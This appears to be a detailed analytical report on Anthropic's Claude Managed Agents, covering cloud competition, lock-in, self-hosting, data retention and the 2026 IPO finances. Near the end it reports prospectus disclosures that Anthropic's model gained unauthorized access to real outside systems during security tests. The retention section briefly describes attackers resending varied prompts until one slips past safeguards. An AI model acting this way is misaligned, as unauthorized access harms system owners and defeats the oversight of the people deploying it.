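|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | 8 April 2026, public beta | Claude | Anthropic's containers or the customer's machines |
| Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI | 28 April 2026, limited preview | OpenAI's | AWS, using AgentCore by default |
| AgentCore managed harness | 17 June 2026, general availability | Any | AWS |
| Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock | 1 December 2026, preview | Claude | The customer's AWS account |

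Choosing between AgentCore and the other three services mostly means weighing the freedom to switch models against how well the harness suits the model. The bug-fixing company could start with Claude on AgentCore and switch to an OpenAI model if it proved better or cheaper. LiteLLM had rejected Managed Agents partly because it didn't allow such a switch. The other harnesses come from the companies that make the models, so their engineers can adjust them for each new release, while a harness built to work with every model may not suit any of them perfectly. It is hard to say how much this matters without a test that gives the same model the same tasks on both kinds of harness.

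Amazon has less at stake in the customer's choice of model than Anthropic or OpenAI. It sells computing whichever model the customer picks, and its AI marketplace also includes models from Meta, Mistral and Amazon itself. In July it began selling OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at the same prices OpenAI charges, and what customers spend on them counts towards their AWS commitments. A company that had used Claude because it was easy to buy through AWS could now buy OpenAI's models just as easily. This removed one of Anthropic's advantages with these customers in the same year that Anthropic was building its own way to reach them.

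Google and Microsoft also have reasons both to sell other companies' models and to favor their own business. Google makes Gemini, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Both still sell Claude, which Anthropic described in April as the only leading AI model available from all three of the largest cloud providers. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) lists Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, alongside Bedrock, as services through which customers who host Managed Agents themselves can send requests to Claude. Customers who use Google or Microsoft this way run Anthropic's harness and buy their tokens from the cloud provider.

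### A new rival or a bigger customer?

Anthropic is arguably moving into the cloud providers' business. Managed Agents supplies hosting, storage, memory and scheduling, which customers might otherwise have bought from a cloud provider or built on its services. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus also reveals plans for Anthropic's own data centers.

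The other reading is that Managed Agents makes Anthropic more dependent on the cloud providers, because every agent uses their computing. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion providing tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. As a rough estimate, at that average rate, the bug-fixing company's $69,000 of tokens would cost Anthropic about $10,000 to produce, and much of that would go to its computing suppliers.

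If the company bought the same tokens through AWS, AWS would also keep a share of the sale, roughly $9,000 to $14,000 by the anonymous estimate. Selling directly might therefore cut what cloud providers receive by about half. These figures apply averages to a single customer, and the estimate of the resale share is weak, but they show why Anthropic would want more customers on its own platform even while it rents the computers.

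The calculation also suggests that customers' agents are not the main source of the dependence. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same six months. Even if the whole $2.4 billion was for computing, serving customers accounted for only about a quarter of that spending. Much of the rest went on developing new models, which would require the chips whether or not Anthropic hosted anyone's agents.

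Because of the minimum payments, the financial effect of each new agent depends on whether Anthropic has spare capacity. If it does, another agent brings in revenue and adds almost no cost, so Managed Agents makes the commitments easier to afford. If it doesn't, running more agents means buying more capacity, probably from the same suppliers. Given the shortages it describes, Anthropic seems to have little spare capacity in 2026, but that could change quickly if demand fell.

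The more serious danger is that a company using an agent to fix bugs can switch it off at any time, while Anthropic has promised to keep paying Amazon until 2036. According to Kahn, Anthropic has been offering business customers cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Agents that run every night may also reduce this risk by making usage steadier.

PitchBook's June assessment of Anthropic gave 15 percent of the total score to independence in computing and 20 percent to how well the company could defend its position against competitors. In *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, an account of Amazon's December conference, the technology analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) argues that AWS wants to govern the work agents do as well as supply the computers. If he is right, Amazon is moving towards Anthropic's new business at least as quickly as the reverse.

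The Bedrock version of Managed Agents fits that view. Anthropic develops the harness, and AWS handles permissions, records and billing. A company trying to replace the cloud providers would have had little reason to agree to this, because it would have most needed to win over AWS's customers. Anthropic seems willing to let others host the agent as long as it uses Anthropic's harness and tokens.

On this evidence, Anthropic has entered only a small part of the cloud business, the software that runs agents, and remains a very large customer for the rest. The planned data centers could eventually reduce its dependence, but it would still owe the payments it has already promised. In the meantime, selling through several clouds gives it some protection, because a customer that leaves AWS for Google can keep using Claude and Anthropic still gets most of the money.

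## Developer-tool companies, lock-in and the move to self-hosting

The cloud providers could host or resell Managed Agents. Smaller companies that sell tools for building agents were more exposed, because Anthropic now charged eight cents an hour for a service that included much of what they offered. BestHub's *Anthropic Blocks Third‑Party Agents, Then Launches Claude Managed Agents* quotes the commentator Aakash Gupta, who wrote that Anthropic had made "every agent orchestration startup" obsolete in one launch. Several of the affected companies instead said their products could work with Managed Agents.

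### Companies with overlapping products

BestHub names LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen, three agent frameworks, as the most exposed. Agent frameworks are libraries that help developers write a harness. Gupta's verdict is too strong, partly because frameworks were already optional. Most of the teams interviewed for the Berkeley-led study had built directly on a model's API. A framework still gives developers control over the loop and lets them call models from different suppliers. Managed Agents allows neither. LangChain also sells monitoring and testing tools, which customers need wherever the agent runs.

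Workflow engines such as Temporal overlap with the session log because they record each completed step of a long job so that it can resume after a crash. A company whose only long job is the agent may no longer need a workflow engine. It probably still needs one if the agent is one step in a longer process, such as a refund that also requires a manager's approval and a payment.

Anthropic had referred users of its Agent SDK to outside sandbox hosts, but in April it began supplying its own sandbox. A month later it let customers use outside hosts again, and the hosts promoted the arrangement. Blaxel, for example, advertises that it runs the agent's code while Anthropic manages the agent loop. Anthropic's documentation now lists 11 such products, including some from AWS and Google.

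The hosts compete on features that Anthropic's standard container may lack. According to Anthropic's May announcement, Cloudflare offers detailed control over outgoing traffic, and Daytona offers sandboxes that customers can pause and later restore intact. Modal supplies graphics processors on demand and says its sandboxes start in under a second. Vercel's firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox. The data company Clay runs an agent on Daytona, and Rogo, which makes AI software for financial firms, is building one on Vercel. These are sales claims, but they show that the hosts kept a role in the new service.

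Arcade, which sells software that connects agents to business applications, published the most detailed response. It praised Anthropic's design and called the two companies' products complementary. In its view, Anthropic had built the infrastructure for the agent's reasoning and left most of the work of connecting it to other systems to customers. Arcade offers three things to fill the gap:

- sign-in for each user, so that an agent sending an email acts with that person's permissions
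- a catalog of tools designed for language models
- central control over which agents can use which tools, including on a customer's own servers

Arcade had a commercial interest in finding a gap in Anthropic's product, and it overstated the gap when it claimed that Anthropic's architecture "requires something like Arcade". Anthropic's vaults already stored users' credentials and added them to requests. But hi120ki's security review had found that anyone with a workspace's API key could access its vaults, so a company with thousands of users had good reason to want more protection.

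### The purchase of Stainless

Anthropic moved further into tool connections on 18 May, when it announced that it was acquiring Stainless. Stainless's software reads a formal description of an API and generates the libraries that developers use to call it. It can also generate an MCP server from the same description, so that agents can use the API's operations as tools.

Anthropic already used Stainless for its own libraries, so the purchase brought an important supplier in-house. Stainless had also supplied OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. The purchase may make it easier for other companies to offer their products to Claude as tools. For example, if the bug-fixing company has an internal ticketing system with a documented API, Stainless's software could automatically produce most of the connection to Claude.

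The purchase threatens Arcade less than it might seem. Arcade argues that ordinary APIs make poor tools for models because they split results across pages and return ambiguous errors. An MCP server generated directly from an API can have the same problems, and someone still has to decide which operations an agent needs.

### What leaving would involve

The main objection to Managed Agents is lock-in, meaning that a customer whose systems depend on a supplier's product finds it hard to leave. A company that uses the Messages API with its own harness can replace Claude and keep everything else. A Managed Agents customer gets the model, the harness and the storage from Anthropic as one product. If Anthropic raises its prices, changes the harness or falls behind a competitor, the customer cannot replace only the part that has become a problem.

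How serious this is depends on what the customer would have to rebuild.

| Part of the agent | What moving it takes |
|---|---|
| The customer's code | Nothing, since it is in the customer's own repository |
| Prompts and rules | Copying the text, then adjusting it for the new model |
| MCP tools | Connecting the same servers to another harness |
| Agent definitions | Entering the model, tools and instructions in another product's format |
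| Memory | Copying the text documents and giving the new agent a way to use them |
| Session history | Downloading the events and converting any that the new system must read |
| Credentials | Setting up another secure store, and possibly asking users to sign in again |
| Harness | Building or choosing a replacement, then testing the agent again |

The customer can take most of its data. Anthropic lets customers download a session's full event history, and memory is ordinary text. After a year of 100 sessions a night, the bug-fixing company would have 36,500 session logs, nearly all describing finished work. It could archive those and convert only the few still in progress.

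The harness is harder to replace because it affects the agent's behavior in ways the customer never wrote down. A new harness will summarize earlier work and report errors differently, so a prompt that worked well may stop working. A company with a good set of tests can find these problems in days. In LangChain's survey, only about half of respondents systematically tested their agents before release, which suggests that many companies would find the problems in production.

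Customers cannot transfer existing agents or sessions from Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Managed Agents to the self-hosted version released in November, according to Cornelißen's German account, *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026). They have to create everything again on their own server. The two versions use the same API, so a customer that creates its agents with a script can mostly run the script again. A customer moving to another company's service would first have to rewrite it.

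### The price of staying independent

A company can avoid this kind of lock-in by running its own harness, but it then has to do the infrastructure work that Anthropic offers to take over. MindStudio, which sells its own tools for building agents, estimates that a minimal self-hosted setup costs $50 to $150 a month in cloud charges. An agent running around the clock on Managed Agents would cost $57.60 a month in hourly fees. The two costs are roughly comparable for one agent, and neither includes tokens.

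Engineers' time matters much more. The bug-fixing company would pay Anthropic about $2,900 a year in hourly fees. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year spent a tenth of their time maintaining an equivalent system, that would cost $20,000 a year, about seven times as much, before counting the months it took to build.

The company also spends about $69,000 a year on tokens, so being able to change models could be worth more than the hosting. If another company's model did the same work for 30 percent less, switching would save about $20,700 a year, roughly enough to pay for the engineer's time. A company with ten times the usage would save over $200,000, while its maintenance work might not grow much. The largest customers therefore lose the most money to lock-in and can most easily pay for the engineering needed to avoid it.

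Companies also have other options. The open-source project Omnara describes its platform as a self-hostable alternative to Claude Managed Agents. Amazon's AgentCore runs a harness that works with any model, but its customers come to depend on AWS instead.

### Moving the sandbox in May

Anthropic responded in two stages to customers who wanted more control. In May it opened a public beta of self-hosted sandboxes, which let customers run the agent's code on their own machines or with an outside host.

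Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the arrangement as a queue. When the bug-fixing company starts a session, Anthropic puts it in the queue. A worker, which is a program running on the company's own machine, collects the session and downloads the agent's memory. Claude then asks for a test run, and the worker runs the tests and sends back the result. If no worker is connected, the session stays in the queue until one is.

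The worker only makes outgoing connections, so the company does not have to open its network to Anthropic. The company must copy the code repository into the sandbox itself, because this version rejects sessions configured for the service to do this. But it can choose more powerful machines and install its own security monitoring, which Anthropic's containers do not allow.

Anthropic also introduced MCP tunnels, in a research preview, which let agents reach tools inside a private network. The customer installs a small gateway that opens one encrypted outgoing connection to Anthropic. An agent can then query an internal database through its MCP server without exposing the server to the public internet. Customers can use a tunnel with either kind of sandbox.

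Anthropic promised in its May announcement that files and repositories would not leave the customer's systems, but whatever the agent reads does leave them. When Claude opens the login file, the worker sends its contents to Anthropic as the result of the tool call, and Anthropic stores them in the session log. A company that could not let Anthropic keep any of its source code still could not use the service. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* pointed out that Anthropic was not giving up full control of the agent.

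### Moving the rest in November

On 12 November Anthropic opened a private beta in which the customer runs the whole service except the model. Anthropic explained that agents were now working unattended on code and internal systems, and that some teams wanted to run more than the sandbox in their own environment. Customers must request access through their Anthropic account team.

The customer operates a server containing the harness, a PostgreSQL database for the session history, and the workers that run the agent's commands. The customer can keep credentials in its existing secrets manager, and employees can sign in through its usual system. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs.

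| | Hosted by Anthropic (April) | Self-hosted sandbox (May) | Self-hosted Managed Agents (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | Anthropic's containers | The customer's machines or a host it chooses | The customer's machines or private cloud |
| Who runs the harness | Anthropic | Anthropic | The customer |
| Who holds the session log | Anthropic | Anthropic | The customer |
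| Who holds the secrets | Anthropic | Anthropic for vaults, the customer for secrets it manages around the sandbox | The customer |
| Where model requests go | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or a cloud provider, directly or through the customer's gateway |
| Status | Public beta | Public beta | Private beta |

The November version brings back much of the work that Managed Agents had removed. The customer has to secure the server and database, install updates, watch for unusual activity and decide when to delete old sessions. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the agent's command line has the same permissions as the worker it runs on, so a badly isolated worker could expose other systems. A company serving several clients needs a separate installation for each one.

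Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* that the customer's firewall enforces the limits on which hosts an agent can reach. The proxy that keeps credentials out of the sandbox covers only MCP tools and "supported API calls", so a customer has to check how its agents connect to anything else.

Cornelißen also lists scheduled runs, webhooks (automatic notifications to other software) and the ready-made skills for Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDF files as missing, and reports that multi-agent work is restricted. The bug-fixing company would need its own scheduler to start the agent each night. Anthropic had not published a price for the server software at launch, so it is unclear whether self-hosting would save the company its hourly fees.

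Self-hosting customers may also have to act within eight hours if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software, according to a report by the technology news site The New Stack, cited in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026). Owen concludes that self-hosting suits only teams that can respond at any hour. A small company with no engineers on call overnight might find meeting that deadline harder than running the server.

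### Only Claude, from several sellers

Reports of the November release differ on which models self-hosted agents can use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Private Beta for Company-Run Claude Agent Infrastructure* (2026) says in its summary that customers can send model requests to "Anthropic or other providers". A table in Cornelißen's article lists the options as Anthropic or a freely chosen provider. Either description could suggest that agents can run on OpenAI or Google models.

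At least as Anthropic offers it, the service runs only Claude models. In its announcement, Anthropic says that customers can send their "requests to Claude" through Anthropic itself, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. All four sell Claude, so the "other providers" in Cornelißen's article are other sellers of the same models. Elsewhere in the article, Cornelißen also describes the Google option as Claude models.

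The remaining option is the customer's own gateway, a program that passes requests on, usually so that the customer can record them or limit spending. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026), a close reading of the documentation, describes the gateway as passing requests to one of the four sellers of Claude. An engineer might be able to make a gateway translate requests for another company's model, but Anthropic does not offer that as a feature, and the harness would still be the one Anthropic designed for Claude.

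Customers who send requests directly to Anthropic also give up some control over which Claude model answers. If a safety filter declines a request, the server by default lets another Claude model respond, which may be less capable. Vonk notes that customers get no alert and would have to find the change in the session record. A setting turns off this fallback. If the bug-fixing agent suddenly produced a poor repair for a security flaw, the company would want to check whether another model had responded before blaming its prompt.

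### What Anthropic still stores

Some companies have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after it returns an answer. These agreements do not cover the hosted service, because Anthropic keeps the transcripts even when a company hosts the sandbox itself.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes an exception for self-hosted Managed Agents because the customer stores the transcripts. Any zero-retention agreement covers their requests to Claude as it would for other uses of the Messages API. Anthropic still has to process each request, which contains the conversation so far, including the contents of files the agent has read, even if it keeps none of that data.

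Since 9 June Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its strongest models, those in the Mythos class such as Fable 5.2, on every platform that offers them. Zero retention is available for these models only if Anthropic expressly authorizes it, and self-hosting doesn't change this. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards.

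A company with a zero-retention agreement could run its bug-fixing agent on Opus 5.5 without Anthropic keeping its code, but it would normally have to accept 30 days of storage to use Fable 5.2. It can limit that storage to one workspace and keep zero retention in the others. If it buys Fable through Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the stored data stays with the cloud provider, which may be enough for a bank that already trusts AWS with its code. Whatever the agreement, Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it.

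Vonk found that each request sent directly to Anthropic carries identifiers for the session, the agent and its environment, and that customers cannot turn them off. The identifiers contain no names or content, but Anthropic can use them to see how much each agent uses Claude. The server does not send them to other providers.

The terms may be narrowing. By 5 December, Anthropic's overview of the service limited the exception to self-hosted agents "under Legacy ZDR", a term it did not explain. The exception may therefore depend on having an older agreement, and a new customer would need to confirm that it qualifies. Anthropic's health-data agreements still exclude Managed Agents, including the self-hosted version. A hospital that sent its requests through a cloud provider would have to rely on that provider's terms.

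### How much of the objection remains

Self-hosting partly addresses the objection about lock-in, because a customer that runs the service no longer has to retrieve its session history, memory or credentials from Anthropic before leaving. The customer also decides when to install updates, except perhaps when Anthropic flags a safety risk, so it can test a new harness before relying on it.

It also gives the customer some choice of supplier. The bug-fixing company could start by buying Claude from Anthropic and later, without needing a new harness, send the same agent's requests to Bedrock to use up a spending commitment or keep its data in a particular region.

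A customer that runs the server itself still depends on Anthropic for the harness and the model. Vonk calls this "a different lock-in than before", which seems right. The customer still needs Anthropic's updates, and to switch to another model it must find another harness and test its agents again.

Like the Bedrock version, this arrangement suits Anthropic because the company keeps selling tokens, including to customers whose security rules had kept them away. Allowing other companies' models would put that revenue at risk.

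Self-hosting most benefits large companies that have already decided to use Claude but cannot let Anthropic hold their records. LiteLLM would still have a reason to decline, because it wanted to change both the model and the harness. If an OpenAI model became better at fixing bugs, the bug-fixing company would still need a new harness to use it, even though its logs and passwords would already be on its own servers.

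## What the October 2026 share prospectus shows about the business

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, six and a half months after Managed Agents went on sale. The filing gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's accounts. Anthropic earned most of its revenue by charging per token and spent more than half of its revenue on computing.

### Who pays Anthropic

Franzen reports that usage-based sales made up 80 percent of revenue in the first half of the year. The company with the overnight bug-fixing agent pays based on usage.

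Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for those months was $33.2 billion, so the five paid about $8.3 billion, or nearly $1.7 billion each on average. At that rate, replacing a year's revenue from one of them would take roughly 30,000 customers like the bug-fixing company, which spends about $72,000 a year on tokens and hourly fees.

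*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the number of large customers on 30 September, measured by the revenue each brought in over the previous 12 months.

| Revenue from the customer over 12 months | Number of customers |
|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | more than 11,900 |
| $1 million or more | more than 1,900 |
| $10 million or more | about 250 |

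The 1,900 are not directly comparable with April's "more than 1,000", which Anthropic had counted by each customer's current pace of spending.

PitchBook confused matters further in June by describing the April customers in terms of "annual contract value", which normally means money that customers have agreed to pay. It praised Anthropic's business as contractual and estimated net revenue retention at 140 percent. The prospectus put retention at about 900 percent, so PitchBook had greatly underestimated how fast customers would increase their spending. The prospectus also warned that much of the revenue had no long-term commitment behind it, which meant customers were freer to leave than PitchBook had suggested.

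Much of the spending probably comes from programming and agents. Business users of Claude who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Anthropic gives $13 a day as typical for Claude Code, so a developer who uses it 20 days a month costs about $260. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes calls Claude Code the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth and says the product's run rate had passed $2.5 billion by February. That was a little under a fifth of the company's total at the time.

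### No separate figure for Managed Agents

In the prospectus, Anthropic divides its products into the Claude Platform, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Managed Agents belongs to the Claude Platform, which Anthropic calls its "comprehensive agentic development environment". Rijo found few concrete figures for individual products, and nobody has reported a revenue or usage figure for Managed Agents from the filing.

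One percent of third-quarter revenue is about $170 million. At $1.99 an hour, the cost of the busier session priced earlier, Managed Agents would have needed roughly 85 million session-hours to bring in that much, or an average of about 39,000 sessions running at once throughout the quarter. A popular service could plausibly reach that level, but there is no public evidence that Managed Agents did.

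A revenue figure would also be hard to interpret. If the bug-fixing company had already been running its agent on its own harness, moving to Managed Agents would shift $69,000 of token spending from one product to another and bring Anthropic only $2,900 in new hourly fees. It would be more useful to know how much customers' spending changed after they moved and how many stayed.

### Costs and cash in the first half

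Franzen and Nolan give these figures from the October filing.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $693 million |
| Cash flow from operations | −$1.5 billion | +$3.93 billion |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about $2 on computing for each dollar of revenue. A year later, it spent about 55 cents. Staff cost $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, and sales, marketing and partnerships cost slightly more.

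Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes the cost of share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. This measure is not part of standard accounting rules, and it somewhat overstates the company's profitability because giving shares to employees dilutes other shareholders' stakes.

This was the first half-year in which Anthropic had positive cash flow. The company attributes the improvement partly to timing, so some of it may not last. If a customer pays in June for tokens it will use in July, or Anthropic pays a June bill in July, cash flow is higher in the first half of the year and lower in the second.

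### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

The operating loss was less than 1 percent of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half. Most of the rest, $72.4 billion, came from a change in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can swap the loan for shares worth $100. If the shares double in value, the investor's claim is worth $200. A company that carries such notes at their current value then has to raise the debt on its books from $100 to $200 and record a $100 loss, even though it has spent no cash. Anthropic's valuation rose steeply in 2026, and the resulting increase in the value of its notes produced one of the largest half-year losses any company has reported.

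Another $8.72 billion of charges on other financial instruments also involved no cash. The lenders get shares at well below their current value, which is in one sense a real cost to existing shareholders, but the company does not have to pay out $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted for practical purposes. He says Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion.

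Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment for financing agreements.

### The weaker third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. This was partly because growth was measured from a larger base, but the increase was also smaller in dollars, at $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter.

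Mowshowitz mainly blames the models. He writes that users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also points to the data-retention rule that Anthropic introduced for its strongest models three weeks before the quarter began. Some companies with zero-retention agreements may have avoided those models because of the rule, but there is no estimate of any lost sales.

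A summer slowdown is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, more than in the first half of that year. The 2025 figures show no sign of a seasonal dip, though very fast growth could have hidden one.

Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. Without price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by $600 million, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent. Prices may matter more later. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, so a customer has to run about two thirds more tasks to spend as much as before.

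Anthropic also needed more computing capacity than it had planned for. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter it had to buy some at short notice and at higher prices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. This is hard to reconcile with a serious loss of customers, unless much of the extra capacity went to research.

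The short-notice computing cost $5.0 billion and helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic's program for matching employees' donations added a $2.0 billion non-cash charge, without which the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, the operating margin still fell from 19 percent to 15 percent, which Nolan attributes largely to the expensive computing.

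### Long computing contracts, short customer commitments

Anthropic has signed long-term contracts to avoid buying at short notice. By the November amendment, its purchase commitments and leases totaled $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports when the payments are due, and the yearly averages below are based on those dates.

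| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's average annual computing payments for 2027 to 2030 are well above its revenue run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. If computing continued to take 55 cents of each dollar of revenue, the company would need annual revenue of about $210 billion to support those payments.

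Anthropic's total commitments had grown to $900.9 billion in a filing about a week later, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion for computing not included in that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Customers have committed to pay Anthropic far less than it has committed to spend on computing. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to record. Even if all of it came in within a year, it would cover only a fifth of that year's computing payments. A single equipment lease commits Anthropic to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The company warns in the prospectus that missing certain obligations could put it in default on other agreements.

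Shorter contracts would reduce this risk but cost more. Suppose a year of computing costs $100 under a long contract and $150 at short notice. If Anthropic uses all of it, the long contract saves $50. If demand halves, Anthropic still owes $100 under the long contract, whereas buying at short notice would cost $75. Booking too little computing proved expensive in the third quarter, but Anthropic has not yet had a quarter that showed the cost of booking too much.

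Anthropic's commitments due by the end of 2030 total $447.5 billion, less than some analysts had feared. Rolfes estimated that Anthropic's value would drop from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up. The $447.5 billion is a minimum, however, and will probably rise.

### Could agents make revenue steadier?

A service like Managed Agents might narrow the gap. The bug-fixing agent runs every night, even when programmers are on holiday. Because it runs while most office workers are asleep, it can use chips that Anthropic pays for around the clock and that might otherwise sit idle. Lock-in also makes the company less likely to switch to a competitor whose tokens are slightly cheaper.

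But lock-in does little to stop a customer from spending less. The customer can pause its scheduled agents without moving any data or rewriting any code. Agents may even make cuts easier, because one engineer can stop hundreds of them in a minute, while a manager who wants employees to use Claude less has to change the habits of hundreds of people.

Some customers had already begun to worry about their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40 percent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. An early Anthropic investor told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises large technology buyers, reports that some organizations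 had already cut back because of usage costs. Forrester told companies to resist the long-term contracts that Anthropic would need to close the gap.

On the generous assumption that Managed Agents supplied a tenth of October's run rate, or $8.1 billion a year, and that its customers were under contract to spend that full amount, contracted revenue would cover 31 percent of the next year's computing payments, up from 20 percent. The service can probably help Anthropic keep customers and make better use of its chips, but only long contracts or large cash reserves would protect the company from a general fall in demand. Demand for Claude grew throughout 2026, so no one yet knows whether companies would cut back on agents more or less than on their other uses of AI if demand fell.

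### Warnings about agents

In the prospectus, Anthropic describes its ambition to have millions of copies of Claude working at once on assignments that last for weeks. It also warns investors that such agents could harm its customers and Anthropic itself. Franzen picks out three of these warnings.

Anthropic says the law is unclear on when an agent can bind the organization that deploys it. For example, if the bug-fixing agent installs a software package and accepts its license terms, that organization might or might not have entered a contract. Anthropic is also unsure whether the limits on liability in its own contracts are enforceable.

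Anthropic also warns that human reviewers may not keep up with agents' speed and complexity. The bug-fixing company runs 100 sessions a night. If each one produces a fix that takes a programmer 15 minutes to check, the company needs 25 hours of review every day, or about three full-time reviewers. It will be tempted to check only some of the fixes or to rely on the fallible automated grader in Managed Agents. Either choice would weaken human review, one of the main safeguards used by companies in the Berkeley-led study.

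Third, the prospectus warns that a sufficiently severe AI incident could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. Some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators of its models also expose the company to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims.

Risk warnings take up about 94 pages of Anthropic's prospectus. They are poor evidence of how likely any of these events is, because they give no probabilities and companies include them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But some describe things that have already happened. Nolan reports that Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its model gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from the company about consumer protection, privacy and product safety, although this does not mean it has found any wrongdoing.

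Anthropic sells Managed Agents to customers as a way to hand over more work, but tells investors that it is uncertain who is responsible for that work. Customers still have to decide which actions need approval and find out whether their own insurance covers an agent's mistakes.

### The November listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, above the expected range of $70 to $78. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*), about 18 times the October run rate and 42 times revenue for the 12 months to September. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", partly because it was unclear how well Anthropic could defend itself against competitors.

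Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering raised about $93.5 billion, $91.6 billion for the company and the rest for existing shareholders who sold. At the same time, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Several of these buyers supply Anthropic with chips or computing, so Anthropic will probably spend some of the money buying from them.

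Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a line of credit. The combined $264 billion equals nearly 60 percent of the computing payments due by the end of 2030. The listing therefore protected Anthropic from a fall in demand much more than Managed Agents is likely to.

New shareholders have little say in how Anthropic uses the money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Investors who think the computing commitments are too large have little recourse except to sell their shares.

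The shares began trading on 19 November and closed at just over $97, up 17 percent, on a day when US stock indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On 24 November they fell below $83 while other AI stocks were also dropping (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). Ten days later they reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within minutes of the market's opening (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*). That was still 38 percent above the offer price.

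These swings did not reflect new quarterly results, because the fourth quarter had not ended. InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis* reported that Anthropic had not announced a date for its first results as a listed company by 22 November, and gave 20 February 2027 as its own provisional estimate. Anthropic had told investors in the prospectus that it did not expect its revenue to keep growing at comparable rates and that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".
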